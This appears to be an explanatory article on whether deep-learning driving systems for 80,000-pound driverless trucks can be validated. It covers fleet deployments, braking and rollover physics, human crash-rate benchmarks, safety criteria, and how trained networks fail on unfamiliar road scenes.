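# Can deep learning be validated for driving 80,000-pound trucks at highway speed?

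## Driverless trucks and the question of proof

A driverless truck carries freight on public roads with no human driver. In the United States, it is typically a tractor-trailer, in which a tractor with the engine and cab pulls a trailer that is most often 53 feet long. Federal law limits the combination to 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) on Interstate highways unless the carrier holds a special permit. That limit is roughly the weight of twenty passenger cars. A truck at the limit commonly carries 12,000 pounds on the steering axle and 34,000 on each of the two pairs of axles behind it. A loaded truck needs more distance to stop than a car does, and hard braking or a sudden swerve can fold the trailer towards the cab at the joint between them.

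Much of the software that replaces the driver is built with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples instead of relying on written rules. Companies already haul commercial freight with such software in Texas and neighbouring states. They have to show that it is safe enough, but there is no settled way to do so.

### The automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving without a human driver. Most designs process information in a series of stages, many times a second. In a Texas case that the Wall Street Journal reported and Financial Express relayed in October 2026, a driverless truck changed lanes to leave more room for a truck stopped on the shoulder. In such a case, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) first detect the stopped truck. Perception software turns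 their signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where those objects could be a few seconds later, including the chance that the stopped truck pulls out or that a car behind closes the gap in the next lane. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, here a lane change, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A detailed map helps the system locate the truck precisely on the road.

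Early detection matters a lot at highway speed. In its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before its first driverless runs, the developer Aurora Innovation says its long-range lidar detects and tracks objects more than 450 metres away. A truck at 65 mph covers that distance in about 15 seconds. Aurora says this gives nearly nine seconds more warning than conventional lidar, which would mean that a conventional sensor detects the same object at about 190 metres.

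Perception almost always relies on trained networks, since nobody has managed to write rules that distinguish a strip of tyre from a shadow in every light. Prediction usually relies on them too, while control mostly uses conventional formulas. Designs differ most in planning. Aurora's planner learns from recordings of expert drivers, within coded rules that the company calls "invariants", such as the rule that the truck must stop at a red light. The learned driving policy is the trained part that turns the output of perception into a choice of manoeuvre. In an end-to-end system, one network, or a chain of networks trained together, maps sensor data to a planned path, and there may be no separate list of objects for engineers to inspect.

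Coded rules are of limited help because they depend on what a trained network perceives. The rule about red lights is easy to read and check, but it takes effect only after the network has classified the light as red. Even if every rule in the planner is sound, the truck can still hit an object that the perception system missed.

### Where the system may drive, and who catches its mistakes

Each developer limits its trucks to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The ODD Aurora set for 2025 covered public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, by day and night, including highway construction zones and light to medium rain. Its trucks cruise at 65 mph and go up to 75 to merge or overtake. At launch, the limits for driverless operation were sustained winds of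 25 mph and gusts of 35. Ice was outside the ODD, so Aurora kept the trucks off icy roads.

An operational design domain (ODD) reduces what the developer must prove, because it needs no evidence about snow if the trucks never drive in snow. But the system must also recognise, while the truck is moving, when conditions are no longer within the domain, for example when a storm arrives halfway between Dallas and Houston.

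SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a human must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, and must handle its own failures without a human fallback. If it cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as being parked on the shoulder. Aurora has remote specialists who review unusual situations, but the truck must slow down or pull over on its own.

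Stopping is often an adequate fallback for a driverless car. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) points out that a tractor-trailer that stops badly can block several lanes or hide the road from other drivers. Stopping a truck safely is itself difficult driving and needs its own evidence.

### Who runs driverless trucks in late 2026

Several earlier attempts at autonomous highway trucking failed. According to Paxton, TuSimple withdrew from the United States, Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, and Waymo and Uber dropped their truck programmes. Of the main companies still working on it, only Aurora hauls freight on American highways with nobody ready to take the wheel.

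Aurora began driverless operations between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company had 10 driverless routes across the Sun Belt and was introducing a second generation of trucks, built on the International LT. The company had validated routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo, and by October it claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles. The commercial case rests on long routes, because federal rules limit a human to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty, or 715 miles at a steady 65 mph. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* describes a route of more than 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which would take over 15 hours at that speed.

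Aurora's driverless fleet is small. The reported counts differ slightly but support no more than a few dozen trucks. Aurora had 10 trucks in driverless operation in December 2025, then deliberately reduced the number to free capacity for validating new lanes and to prepare for the new hardware. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Financial Express, put the fleet at 30 trucks in autumn 2026. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, which covers the company's 28 October results, reports that more than 20 driverless trucks had been built and were about to join the fleet. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an investor page dated 4 December, lists more than 20 "built or in the fleet".

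Aurora aims to have 200 trucks in operation by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. *Aurora* (2026), from finanzen.at, cites a Land Line report that the company expected to reach a rate of 20 trucks a week in early December, after supply delays and quality checks had slowed assembly. At that rate, going from 30 trucks to 200 would take eight and a half weeks, until about the beginning of February, so Aurora looks likely to miss its 2026 target unless production speeds up. The same rate yields about 1,040 trucks a year, and building 30,000 would take nearly 29 years. Some of the reported demand is also uncommitted, since Charger Logistics' plan for up to 500 Aurora trucks is a non-binding letter of intent, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie*.

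Kodiak AI is the nearest follower on the highway. It hauls freight with its system between Dallas, Houston, Oklahoma City, Atlanta and El Paso, and at the end of 2025 its customer Atlas Energy Solutions was operating 20 Kodiak self-driving trucks in the Permian Basin, the West Texas oilfield. Paxton describes that sand-hauling business as a move away from the interstates into constrained surroundings, so it is weak evidence about driving at highway speed. Kodiak's highway trucks still carry a human. The company planned to remove that person from its Dallas–Houston runs by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). UA.News' *Kodiak to supply DTL with 75 driverless trucks for US highways* gives the month as December and the customer as IKEA. Kodiak's chief executive called its daily freight runs on three Texas routes pilot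 projects. Its first binding highway order, 75 trucks for the carrier DTL Transport, starts in 2028. In California, where the rules require a safety driver behind the wheel, Kodiak was testing a handful of trucks in August, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a unit of the Swedish truck maker, works with the Canadian developer Waabi. In early October 2026, Volvo trucks with Waabi's driving system began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston for the shipping network Warp, according to Evertiq's *Volvo krokar arm med Waabi och levererar styckegods med autonoma lastbilar* (2026). In December, Nichols (2026) reported a second service, hauling cement, in *Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*. "Autonomous" does not mean driverless in either case. Waabi plans to go driverless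 in 2027, starting on Volvo's platform, according to a Russian news report, *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026), which adds that the companies have not disclosed how many trucks are on the cement run or whether a safety driver is in the cab. In 2025, Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, was also aiming for a commercial launch in 2027.

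### What a person in the cab changes

A driverless mile is a mile on a public road with no human ready to take over. An observer in the rear seat does not count as a driver, but a job title does not reliably show whether someone is ready to take over. On some trips, an Aurora employee sits in the back of the new trucks to gather feedback and help with breakdowns. Lockridge quotes a company blog post saying that this person is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving". Kodiak's "safety observer" has a different job. The company reports that its trucks complete the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control. This is an achievement only if the observer could take control, so those miles are supervised.

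After Aurora's launch in 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer in the driver's seat of its trucks, and Aurora agreed. Aurora said that the request had nothing to do with safety or technical problems and that observers "do not interact with the truck" in driverless mode. If so, the miles count as driverless, but outsiders have to rely on Aurora's word that an observer would not have taken the wheel in an emergency.

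A supervised mile tests the human and the software together. When a safety driver brakes early, nobody learns for certain what the system would have done a second later. Aurora treats supervised and driverless operation separately in its safety argument. With a human at the wheel, the argument includes claims about how controllable the vehicle is and how the company hires and trains its operators. Those claims no longer apply once the operator is gone, and Aurora has to replace them with evidence about the system.

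### The question

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it is safe enough in real use, including where the requirements are incomplete. If a requirement states that the system must detect a stationary vehicle in its lane at 300 metres, a team can verify this on a test track with parked cars and trucks. If nobody thought to write a requirement for detecting an overturned trailer that shows only its underside, checking whether the system would detect one is part of validation.

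Open roads produce an endless supply of such cases. The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and that a truck meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. The truck then meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that has driven 500,000 miles has had about 50 such encounters, so it has almost certainly never met at least 9,900 of the kinds. Aurora concedes that "we cannot possibly test every situation that we may encounter on a real roadway".

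A driving system can cause harm even when every part works, if its abilities fall short of what the situation requires. The standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards, and its field is called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades, and whose software therefore tracks the load wrongly. Aurora says its own system has encountered such loads and can respond to them. Unknown hazards are hard to illustrate because any example someone can name is no longer unknown. Conditions on the road can also differ from the data a network was trained on. This is called distribution shift, and a new route, an unfamiliar trailer or a different layout of traffic cones can each cause it.

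The question is what evidence would justify confidence that the learned parts of a truck's driving system react acceptably across situations that nobody can test in full. One common criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that the automated system should cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. The standard cannot be zero crashes, since no driver meets it.

Developers offer several kinds of evidence. Miles on the road show how the whole system behaves in real traffic, but only in the traffic it happens to meet. In scenario testing, engineers describe a traffic situation, including the road, actors and movements, and can vary it to create different tests. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the scenarios cover the system's operational design domain (ODD). Much of this testing happens in simulation. In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings respond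 to the driving system, so a simulated car may brake when the truck cuts in. Mathematical proof can rule out certain outcomes, provided that its assumptions hold on the road. Developers can also limit how much depends on the neural network, for instance by adding a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the driving system's output while it drives and can override it. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

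## The level of safety a loaded truck needs

### Energy and stopping distance

At 65 mph, an 80,000-pound truck has about 15 megajoules of kinetic energy and a 4,000-pound car about 0.77, so the truck's brakes have to turn 20 times as much energy into heat to stop it. Mass also largely determines who gets hurt in a crash. If the two collide head-on at 65 mph each and move on together, the car's velocity changes by about 124 mph and the truck's by about 6 mph. In 2024, 96% of the occupants who died in two-vehicle crashes between a passenger vehicle and a large truck were in the passenger vehicle, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026) from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

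To stop, a truck first travels at full speed until the brakes take hold and then slows at a roughly constant rate. The total distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. Doubling the speed doubles the distance lost to the delay and quadruples the braking distance.

*2.6 Controlling Speed*, a section of the Georgia Department of Driver Services manual for commercial drivers, gives a braking distance of about 216 feet (66 metres) from 55 mph on dry pavement with good brakes. That is a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², a little under half the acceleration of gravity. At the same deceleration, a truck needs 92 metres to brake from 65 mph. According to the manual, wet roads can double stopping distance. If only the braking distance doubles, the deceleration falls to 2.3 m/s² and the truck needs 184 metres to brake from 65 mph.

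The delay is longer for a truck than for a car because compressed air has to flow through the lines before the brakes work. Georgia DDS's *5.4 Using Air Brakes* puts this lag at half a second or more, and a truck at 65 mph travels about 15 metres in half a second. An alert human also needs 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to react, so the total is about three seconds. As an illustration, an ADS that commanded the brakes half a second after recognising the hazard would have a total delay of one second.

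| Speed and road | ADS, 1-second delay | Human driver, 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 65 mph, dry | 121 m | 179 m |
| 65 mph, wet | 213 m | 271 m |
| 75 mph, dry | 156 m | 223 m |
| 75 mph, wet | 278 m | 345 m |

At 65 mph, the faster reaction shortens the stopping distance by 58 metres, but a wet road lengthens it by 92, so even a computer that reacts instantly cannot drive in the rain as if the road were dry. Georgia DDS advises drivers to slow down by about a third on wet roads. This roughly offsets a halved deceleration, because a truck at two-thirds of the speed has four-ninths of the kinetic energy.

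Federal law sets a slightly stricter standard for new tractors. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the stopping-distance limit from 60 mph as 250 feet for the vast majority of loaded tractors and 310 feet for a small minority of very heavy ones. The agency's formula assumes that deceleration builds up evenly over 0.45 seconds, which adds about as much distance as a delay of half that time before full braking. For a 250-foot stop, the formula gives a steady deceleration of 5.1 m/s² after the build-up. With the same build-up and steady deceleration, a truck travelling at 65 mph would stop about 89 metres after the brakes are applied, compared with 107 metres using the Georgia figures.

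Real brakes vary a lot around these values. Six typical tractors that manufacturers tested stopped from 60 mph in 219 to 224 feet, within the limit. But NHTSA chose another tractor for research because it had earlier stopped in 249 feet, and it needed about 295 feet when engineers prepared it for new tests. The test behind the limit, which dates from the 2009 version of NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, uses a tractor loaded to its rated weight and towing a control trailer without brakes, so it does not directly measure a complete 80,000-pound truck. For trucks already in service, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 393.52 Brake performance* (2002) sets its stopping test at 20 mph, where a truck has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph. An ADS therefore needs a cautious estimate of its truck's current braking ability, and validation that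 uses one fixed braking value may not represent any real truck.

### How far ahead the truck must see

Highway engineers already design for stopping distance. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) says a driver traveling near the design speed should generally be able to see far enough to stop before reaching a stationary object. Georgia's Department of Driver Services similarly tells drivers to always be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead.

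An ADS has to recognise that an object is worth stopping for, so the range it needs is the stopping distance plus the distance the truck covers while the perception software confirms what the object is. Aurora claims a lidar range of more than 450 metres, which would leave a useful amount of time for this. At 65 mph on a dry road, the truck could travel 329 metres, for about 11 seconds, before it must decide to brake. On a wet road it would have about 8 seconds, and at 75 mph in the wet about 5.

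Aurora's other claim, "nearly nine seconds" of extra warning, implied a range of about 190 metres for conventional lidar. On a dry road, a truck with that range would have just over two seconds to spare at 65 mph. On a wet road, the range would be 23 metres too short, and the truck would have to slow to about 61 mph. So the two claims are consistent, and the extra range matters for safety, especially on wet roads.

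The comparison still overstates the product's advantage because it sets one lidar against another, although a truck with conventional lidar would also carry cameras and radar, which can detect some objects further away. The nine seconds also apply only to objects that are stationary or nearly so. A truck and a wrong-way driver, each travelling at 65 mph, would close the 450 metres in under eight seconds, so the gain would have to be less than nine. Aurora itself describes rain and fog as conditions that challenge cameras and lidar, so the truck's sensors may have a shorter range just when it needs more distance to stop.

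Detection range also depends on the object's size, and Aurora gives the range without saying how large or reflective the object is. A stopped trailer is much easier to detect than a tyre carcass. If neighbouring laser beams were 0.1 degrees apart, for example, they would be almost 80 centimetres apart at 450 metres, and a carcass 30 centimetres high could lie between them.

If the system recognises a stopped car only at 100 metres on a dry road, the truck has 71 metres left for braking after the one-second delay. It hits the car at about 31 mph with 3.5 megajoules of kinetic energy, more than four times what the car would have at 65 mph. To stop in time, the truck would have to be travelling at 58 mph or less, or 43 mph or less in the wet.

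Newer sensors should ease the problem. Ezzy (2026), in *Autonomous Trucking*, slides that Aurora's government-relations director presented at a California meeting, shows a range chart for the next generation of the lidar that runs to 1,000 metres, and claims "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon". A truck at 65 mph does take 34 seconds to reach a stationary object 1,000 metres away, but on a wet road the system would have to begin stopping after about 27. The lidar also needs a clear view. Roads built to FHWA's principle guarantee enough visibility for a person to stop, which may be far less than a kilometre on a bend or just before the crest of a hill. A better lidar doesn't help in those places, and the truck has to rely on its speed, its brakes and its short reaction time.

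### When braking is the hazard

A truck that brakes hard whenever its software is uncertain can be hit from behind, because the traffic following it has to stop as well. Suppose a second truck with identical brakes is following, and its human driver needs 2.5 seconds to perceive the problem and react. The brake lag is the same for both trucks and cancels out, but the second truck travels 73 metres before its driver touches the pedal. If it follows more closely than that, it hits the first one. An ADS can choose the gap in front of it, a choice that the mathematical proofs discussed later turn into a formal rule, but it has much less control over the gap behind.

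NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) reports that in 21.2% of fatal two-vehicle crashes in 2024, the other vehicle ran into the rear of the truck. The truck ran into the rear of the other vehicle in only 6.6%. These figures exclude crashes between two large trucks. They are weak evidence about needless braking because they don't show how many of the trucks had braked suddenly, and in 6.3% of the crashes the truck was stopped on the road, no doubt sometimes for good reason. They do show that the rear of a truck is dangerous to run into. One reason, according to IIHS, is that trucks sit higher off the ground, so a smaller vehicle can slide underneath.

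Every perception system has to trade missed obstacles against false alarms. Suppose a truck meets one ambiguous object per mile, such as a shadow, a plastic bag or a patch of new asphalt, and brakes hard for one in 10,000 of them. A fleet of 200 such trucks, each driving 1,000 miles a day, would brake hard for nothing 20 times a day. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but that raises the chance that it will ignore a real obstacle.

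The main benefit of long range is that the truck can react gently. If the system recognises a stopped car at 450 metres, it can stop with a steady deceleration of 1 m/s², about a fifth of what hard braking demands. At 190 metres it needs 2.6 m/s², which is more than the wet road in the earlier calculation allows. The extra time also lets the truck ease off, keep watching and change lanes if the object turns out to be real. A fair test of an ADS therefore has to count unnecessary braking as well as collisions, since otherwise a system could pass every obstacle test by stopping for everything.

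### What the load and trailer change

A tractor may pull a full trailer in the morning and an empty one in the afternoon, so its total weight varies much more than a car's. An empty truck can be harder to stop than a full one. Georgia DDS explains that brakes, tyres and springs on heavy vehicles work best fully loaded, and that an empty truck has less traction. Aurora regularly hauls dry vans, refrigerated trailers and containers, and each combination brakes and steers a little differently.

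The higher a truck's load, the less sharply the truck can swerve without tipping over. A rigid vehicle tips when its sideways acceleration exceeds g × w/(2h), where g is the acceleration of gravity, w is the distance between the left and right wheels, and h is the height of the centre of gravity. If the wheels are 1.9 metres apart, the limit is 4.2 m/s² with the centre of gravity at 2.2 metres, and 6.2 m/s² with dense cargo on the floor and the centre of gravity at 1.5 metres. Real trucks tip at lower accelerations because their tyres and suspension flex.

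If the truck moves one lane (3.7 metres) sideways along a smooth S-shaped path in T seconds, its peak sideways acceleration is 2π × 3.7/T². A two-second swerve peaks at 5.8 m/s², which tips the truck with the high load but, on these simple assumptions, not the one with the low load. A three-second swerve peaks at 2.6 m/s² and both trucks stay upright, but at 65 mph each travels 87 metres during the swerve. An escape path that is safe with one load can therefore be fatal with another, even though the cameras show the same scene. The planner needs information about the load that the road-facing sensors cannot supply.

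Rollover is a large part of the danger to people in trucks. IIHS found that 47% of the truck occupants who died in 2024 were in trucks that rolled over, compared with 20% of the car occupants who died. Georgia DDS warns that trucks with a high centre of gravity can roll over even at the posted speed limit for a curve, so requiring the truck to obey speed limits would not prevent these rollovers.

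Jackknifing begins when wheels lock. A locked tyre slides and no longer holds its direction, so the tractor can turn in towards the trailer, or the trailer can swing out. Antilock brakes sense that a wheel is about to lock and reduce the pressure. They help the driver keep steering but do not always shorten the stop. Both the tractor and the trailer need them, because a tractor without them can still jackknife and a trailer without them can still swing out. Braking in a curve increases the risk, since the tyres have to steer and slow the truck with the same limited grip.

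Brake faults also complicate the fallback. Overheated brakes fade, and if some brakes are out of adjustment, the others have to do more of the braking. If the air pressure falls to between 20 and 45 psi, spring brakes come on automatically. They do not act on every axle, so a heavily loaded truck takes a long time to stop, while a light one may skid. Georgia DDS advises drivers to stop while there is still enough air for the foot brake. An ADS that has to reach a minimal risk condition faces the same choice, and it must detect the leak while there is still enough air to stop this way.

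### How often human-driven trucks crash

NHTSA defines a large truck as any truck or van above 10,000 pounds, excluding buses and motor homes. In 2024, these trucks traveled 329.6 billion miles in the United States, and 5,340 people died in crashes that involved them. Of those killed, 70% were in other vehicles, 17% were in the trucks, and 12% were pedestrians, cyclists or others outside any vehicle.

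| Trucks in crashes, 2024 | Per 100 million truck miles | Average miles between events |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 1.58 | 63 million |
| Injury crashes | 37 | 2.7 million |
| All police-reported crashes | 166 | 600,000 |

The first two rates are NHTSA's, and the third follows from its estimate of 548,521 trucks in police-reported crashes. All three count trucks, so a crash between two trucks counts twice. They also include crashes the truck driver did nothing to cause. Anyone comparing a driverless fleet with these rates has to count the fleet's crashes the same way, regardless of fault.

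None of these rates describes a tractor-trailer on an interstate. IIHS's *Large trucks* notes that large trucks do a bigger share of their driving on interstates, the safest roads, than passenger vehicles do. NHTSA found that 25% of fatal large-truck crashes happened on interstates. If interstates carried half of all large-truck miles, which is an assumption, the rate there would be about 1.58 × 0.25/0.5, or 0.8 per 100 million miles. At 40%, it would be about 1.0. A fleet that drives mostly on interstates could therefore match the national average and still do worse than human truck drivers on the same roads.

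The type of truck has the opposite effect. Almost a third of the large trucks in fatal crashes were rated at 26,000 pounds or less, and many of those were delivery trucks and other vehicles unlike a tractor-trailer. Crashes involving heavier trucks are more likely to be fatal. NHTSA's figures show 64 heavy trucks in fatal crashes for every 1,000 in injury crashes, compared with 30 for medium trucks. Mass probably explains part of this difference and speed another part, since heavy trucks do more of their driving on fast roads. IIHS attributes 58% of the deaths to crashes that involved a tractor-trailer, but nobody can turn that share into a rate without knowing how many miles tractor-trailers drove on each type of road.

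The target also depends on the source of the crash rate. For 2023, IIHS gives 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for large-truck drivers, while NHTSA gives 1.63 trucks in fatal crashes over the same distance. A developer that used the IIHS figure would have a target about a fifth stricter than one that used NHTSA's. NHTSA's rate has also varied between 1.58 and 1.77 since 2020.

Truck drivers are a tougher comparison than car drivers when it comes to alcohol. Only 4% of the large-truck drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, compared with 25% of passenger-car drivers. Human truck drivers therefore already provide much of the benefit that people expect from a driver who never drinks. Fatigue leaves more room for improvement. IIHS calls it a known crash risk and cites surveys in which many truck drivers admitted to working longer than the rules allow.

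The best single benchmark for calculations is NHTSA's rate of 1.58 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles, or about one per 63 million miles. The rate is official and recent, and its definition is public. It is probably too lenient for interstate driving, so matching it would not show that a fleet is as safe as the drivers it replaces. The corresponding benchmark for injury crashes is 37 trucks per 100 million truck miles.

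### What counts as safe enough

A benchmark of human driving does not determine how much better a machine should be, or whether an average is the right basis for comparison.

The strictest model comes from aviation, where regulators require each failure condition that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on past serious accidents, which happened about once per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or about one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among about 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one in a billion for each.

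Human-driven trucks are near the same starting point. At a steady 65 mph, one fatal crash per 63 million miles is about one per million hours. If all large trucks in the country met a limit of one fatal crash per billion hours for the whole truck, about five trucks a year would be in fatal crashes instead of 5,218. No ADS could achieve that alone, because other people would still drive into trucks. The limit would therefore have to cover only crashes caused by failures of the ADS, and someone would have to decide which crashes those were.

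A fixed rate is attractive because it does not depend on how badly people drive and because engineers can divide it among components. It works well for a brake valve, whose failures can be counted in a laboratory, but much less well for a learned driving policy, which may drive perfectly for a million hours and then fail every time it encounters a certain kind of trailer. The policy's failures depend on the conditions it encounters, and there is no equivalent for the open road of the list of 100 dangerous conditions.

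Car-industry standards instead define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 and its companion ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, both use this definition. For each hazard, engineers ask how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still avoid the harm. Harm is harder to avoid with a driverless truck, because there is no driver to take over and only other road users can still get out of the way.

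This criterion is useful because it does not allow a good average safety record to excuse a known defect. If engineers discover that a truck does not respond to people kneeling beside a broken-down car, and they can fix the problem, the risk is unreasonable even if the fleet has an excellent record. However, the criterion sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so someone has to judge, and currently that is mostly the developer. Aurora, for instance, says it assessed its own conformance to the voluntary standards it follows.

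Positive risk balance again compares driverless trucks with human drivers. The moral case for it is strong. If driverless trucks reduced deaths in large-truck crashes by 10% across the country, about 530 more people would survive each year, and a regulator who insisted on perfection would be accepting those deaths. Data can also contradict a claim to have met this criterion, which makes it harder to manipulate than a judgement about what is reasonable.

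But an average can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose every large truck in the country became driverless, with an empty cab, and crashed as often as trucks do now. Eliminating the 920 deaths of truck occupants would cut total deaths by 17%, without the software making anyone else safer. Now suppose the trucks were also bad at recognising people on foot or on bicycles, and deaths outside vehicles doubled from 667 to 1,334. Total deaths would still be about 5% lower than today. Pedestrians and cyclists would have good reason to object, because they gain little from cheaper freight and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the added risk.

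This kind of harm is plausible for a trained system, which tends to be weakest where it has few training examples. Aurora says pedestrians are rare on the highways where its trucks mostly drive, and people crouching or lying down are rarer still, so it collects data on them on closed tracks.

The criteria work better together than alone. The human crash rate can set an upper limit on total harm, the hazard-by-hazard test can address defects engineers already know about, and separate comparisons for drivers, pedestrians and other groups can show who bears the remaining risk. But the separate comparisons require more driving. Deaths of people outside vehicles occur about once in 490 million truck miles, so a developer would need far more miles to detect a doubling of these deaths than a doubling of all fatal crashes.

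## Why a trained network cannot be checked like ordinary software

### From requirement to test

Suppose a truck must stop while it still has enough air for the foot brake. In ordinary safety software, an engineer writes this as a numerical requirement, such as that the truck must start to pull over when the pressure falls below 70 psi. The programmers record which lines of code implement the requirement, a colleague reviews those lines, and testers try pressures just above and just below the limit. They don't need to try every pressure, because the code has one branch for low pressure and another for everything else, so a correct result at 69 psi is good evidence that the software will also respond correctly at 60. Such software can still have bugs, but an inspector knows where to look for them.

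None of these steps works the same way for a trained network. The network receives only numbers from sensors, so a complete version of the requirement "detect every pedestrian" would have to define which patterns of pixels are people, including someone crouching beside a wheel at night in the rain. In a camera that resolves 60 pixels per degree, a person 300 metres away is about 20 pixels tall. Nobody can write that definition. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point about ten years ago in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, saying that with machine learning, "you don't know how to write the requirements". Developers use labelled examples instead, which give the correct answer only for the cases they contain.

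Reviewing the network doesn't help much either. An engineer can print its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but there may be many millions of them, and each can affect the output for almost any image. No group of weights corresponds to "pedestrian" the way a few lines of code correspond to low air pressure. Retraining can change all the weights at once. If a developer adds pictures of fallen motorcycles to the training data, the network may get worse at recognising something else, and a reviewer can't rule this out by comparing the old weights with the new. Mathematical tools can prove some narrow properties of a network, as a later section explains.

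That leaves testing, but each test supports a weaker conclusion than it would for ordinary software. A network that detects a person at 100 metres and at 120 will probably detect the same person at 110, because similar inputs usually give similar outputs, but nobody knows exactly how similar the inputs have to be. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases his criticism in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* on this need for similarity, arguing that machine learning works to the extent that the real world resembles the training data.

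### How trained networks fail on the road

The long tail is a problem partly because training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average error over all examples. If a situation makes up one in a million examples, a network that gets it wrong every time loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. Developers can make rare examples count more, but only those they have collected.

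A highway example is an overturned trailer whose load blocks every lane. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests similar scenes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pairs an ordinary route with a second one that has the same location and traffic but one unfamiliar change. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, scored 69.5% lower than on the ordinary routes. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so it failed even with perfect perception. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, scored 26.7% lower and also did not stop reliably.

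Distribution shift can cause failures even in everyday traffic. In *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, De Candido (2023) used two public datasets of highway driving to study networks that predict when a vehicle will change lanes. The differences between the datasets cut accuracy by up to 70%, although both show lane changes on highways. A truck that predicts lane changes well between Dallas and Houston may therefore do worse on a highway where drivers leave smaller gaps.

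A network can also learn a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Koopman gives the example of engineers who use people in orange safety shirts to train a car to avoid pedestrians. The network may learn to recognise either people or orange shirts, and a test with the same shirts cannot show which. On a highway, the cue might be the warning sign ahead of a lane closure, which wind could knock over. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed either the main warning sign or the cones from a construction site that still blocked the lane. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 out of 100 to zero without the sign, and PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to zero without the cones.

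Unfamiliar objects can produce confident mistakes. A typical classifier gives each class it knows a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ

The network's probabilities always add up to one, whatever is in front of the camera. If an unknown object scores 6 for "road", 1 for "car" and 0 for "person", the network gives "road" a probability of 99%. This number compares the known classes with each other and does not measure whether the object belongs to any of them. On a highway, the object could be a stationary trailer with a landscape photograph on its rear doors. *Fail2Drive* tested driving models in simulation by blocking the road with a wall, which in four out of five cases showed a full-size picture of a road. The scores of the four strongest learned models all fell from about 100 to zero. One of them, SimLingo, planned a path along the road in the picture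 and identified a vehicle in the picture.

Extra sensors do not always prevent such errors. In March 2023, a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former safety adviser to NHTSA, recounts Cruise's explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The software had used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where this one ended, and it rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly.

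Small changes to an image can also change a network's output greatly, because an image contains millions of values and a tiny change in each can add up. Mist or dust can cause this by accident, and people can cause it on purpose. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) cites experiments in which small marks on a traffic sign made software read it as a different sign. Tests on randomly chosen images would almost never include the particular pattern that causes such an error.

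### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers often measure a perception system by the share of objects it detects across many recorded frames. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, note that standard measures penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as missing a vehicle 10 metres straight ahead. They instead calculated how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. In two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

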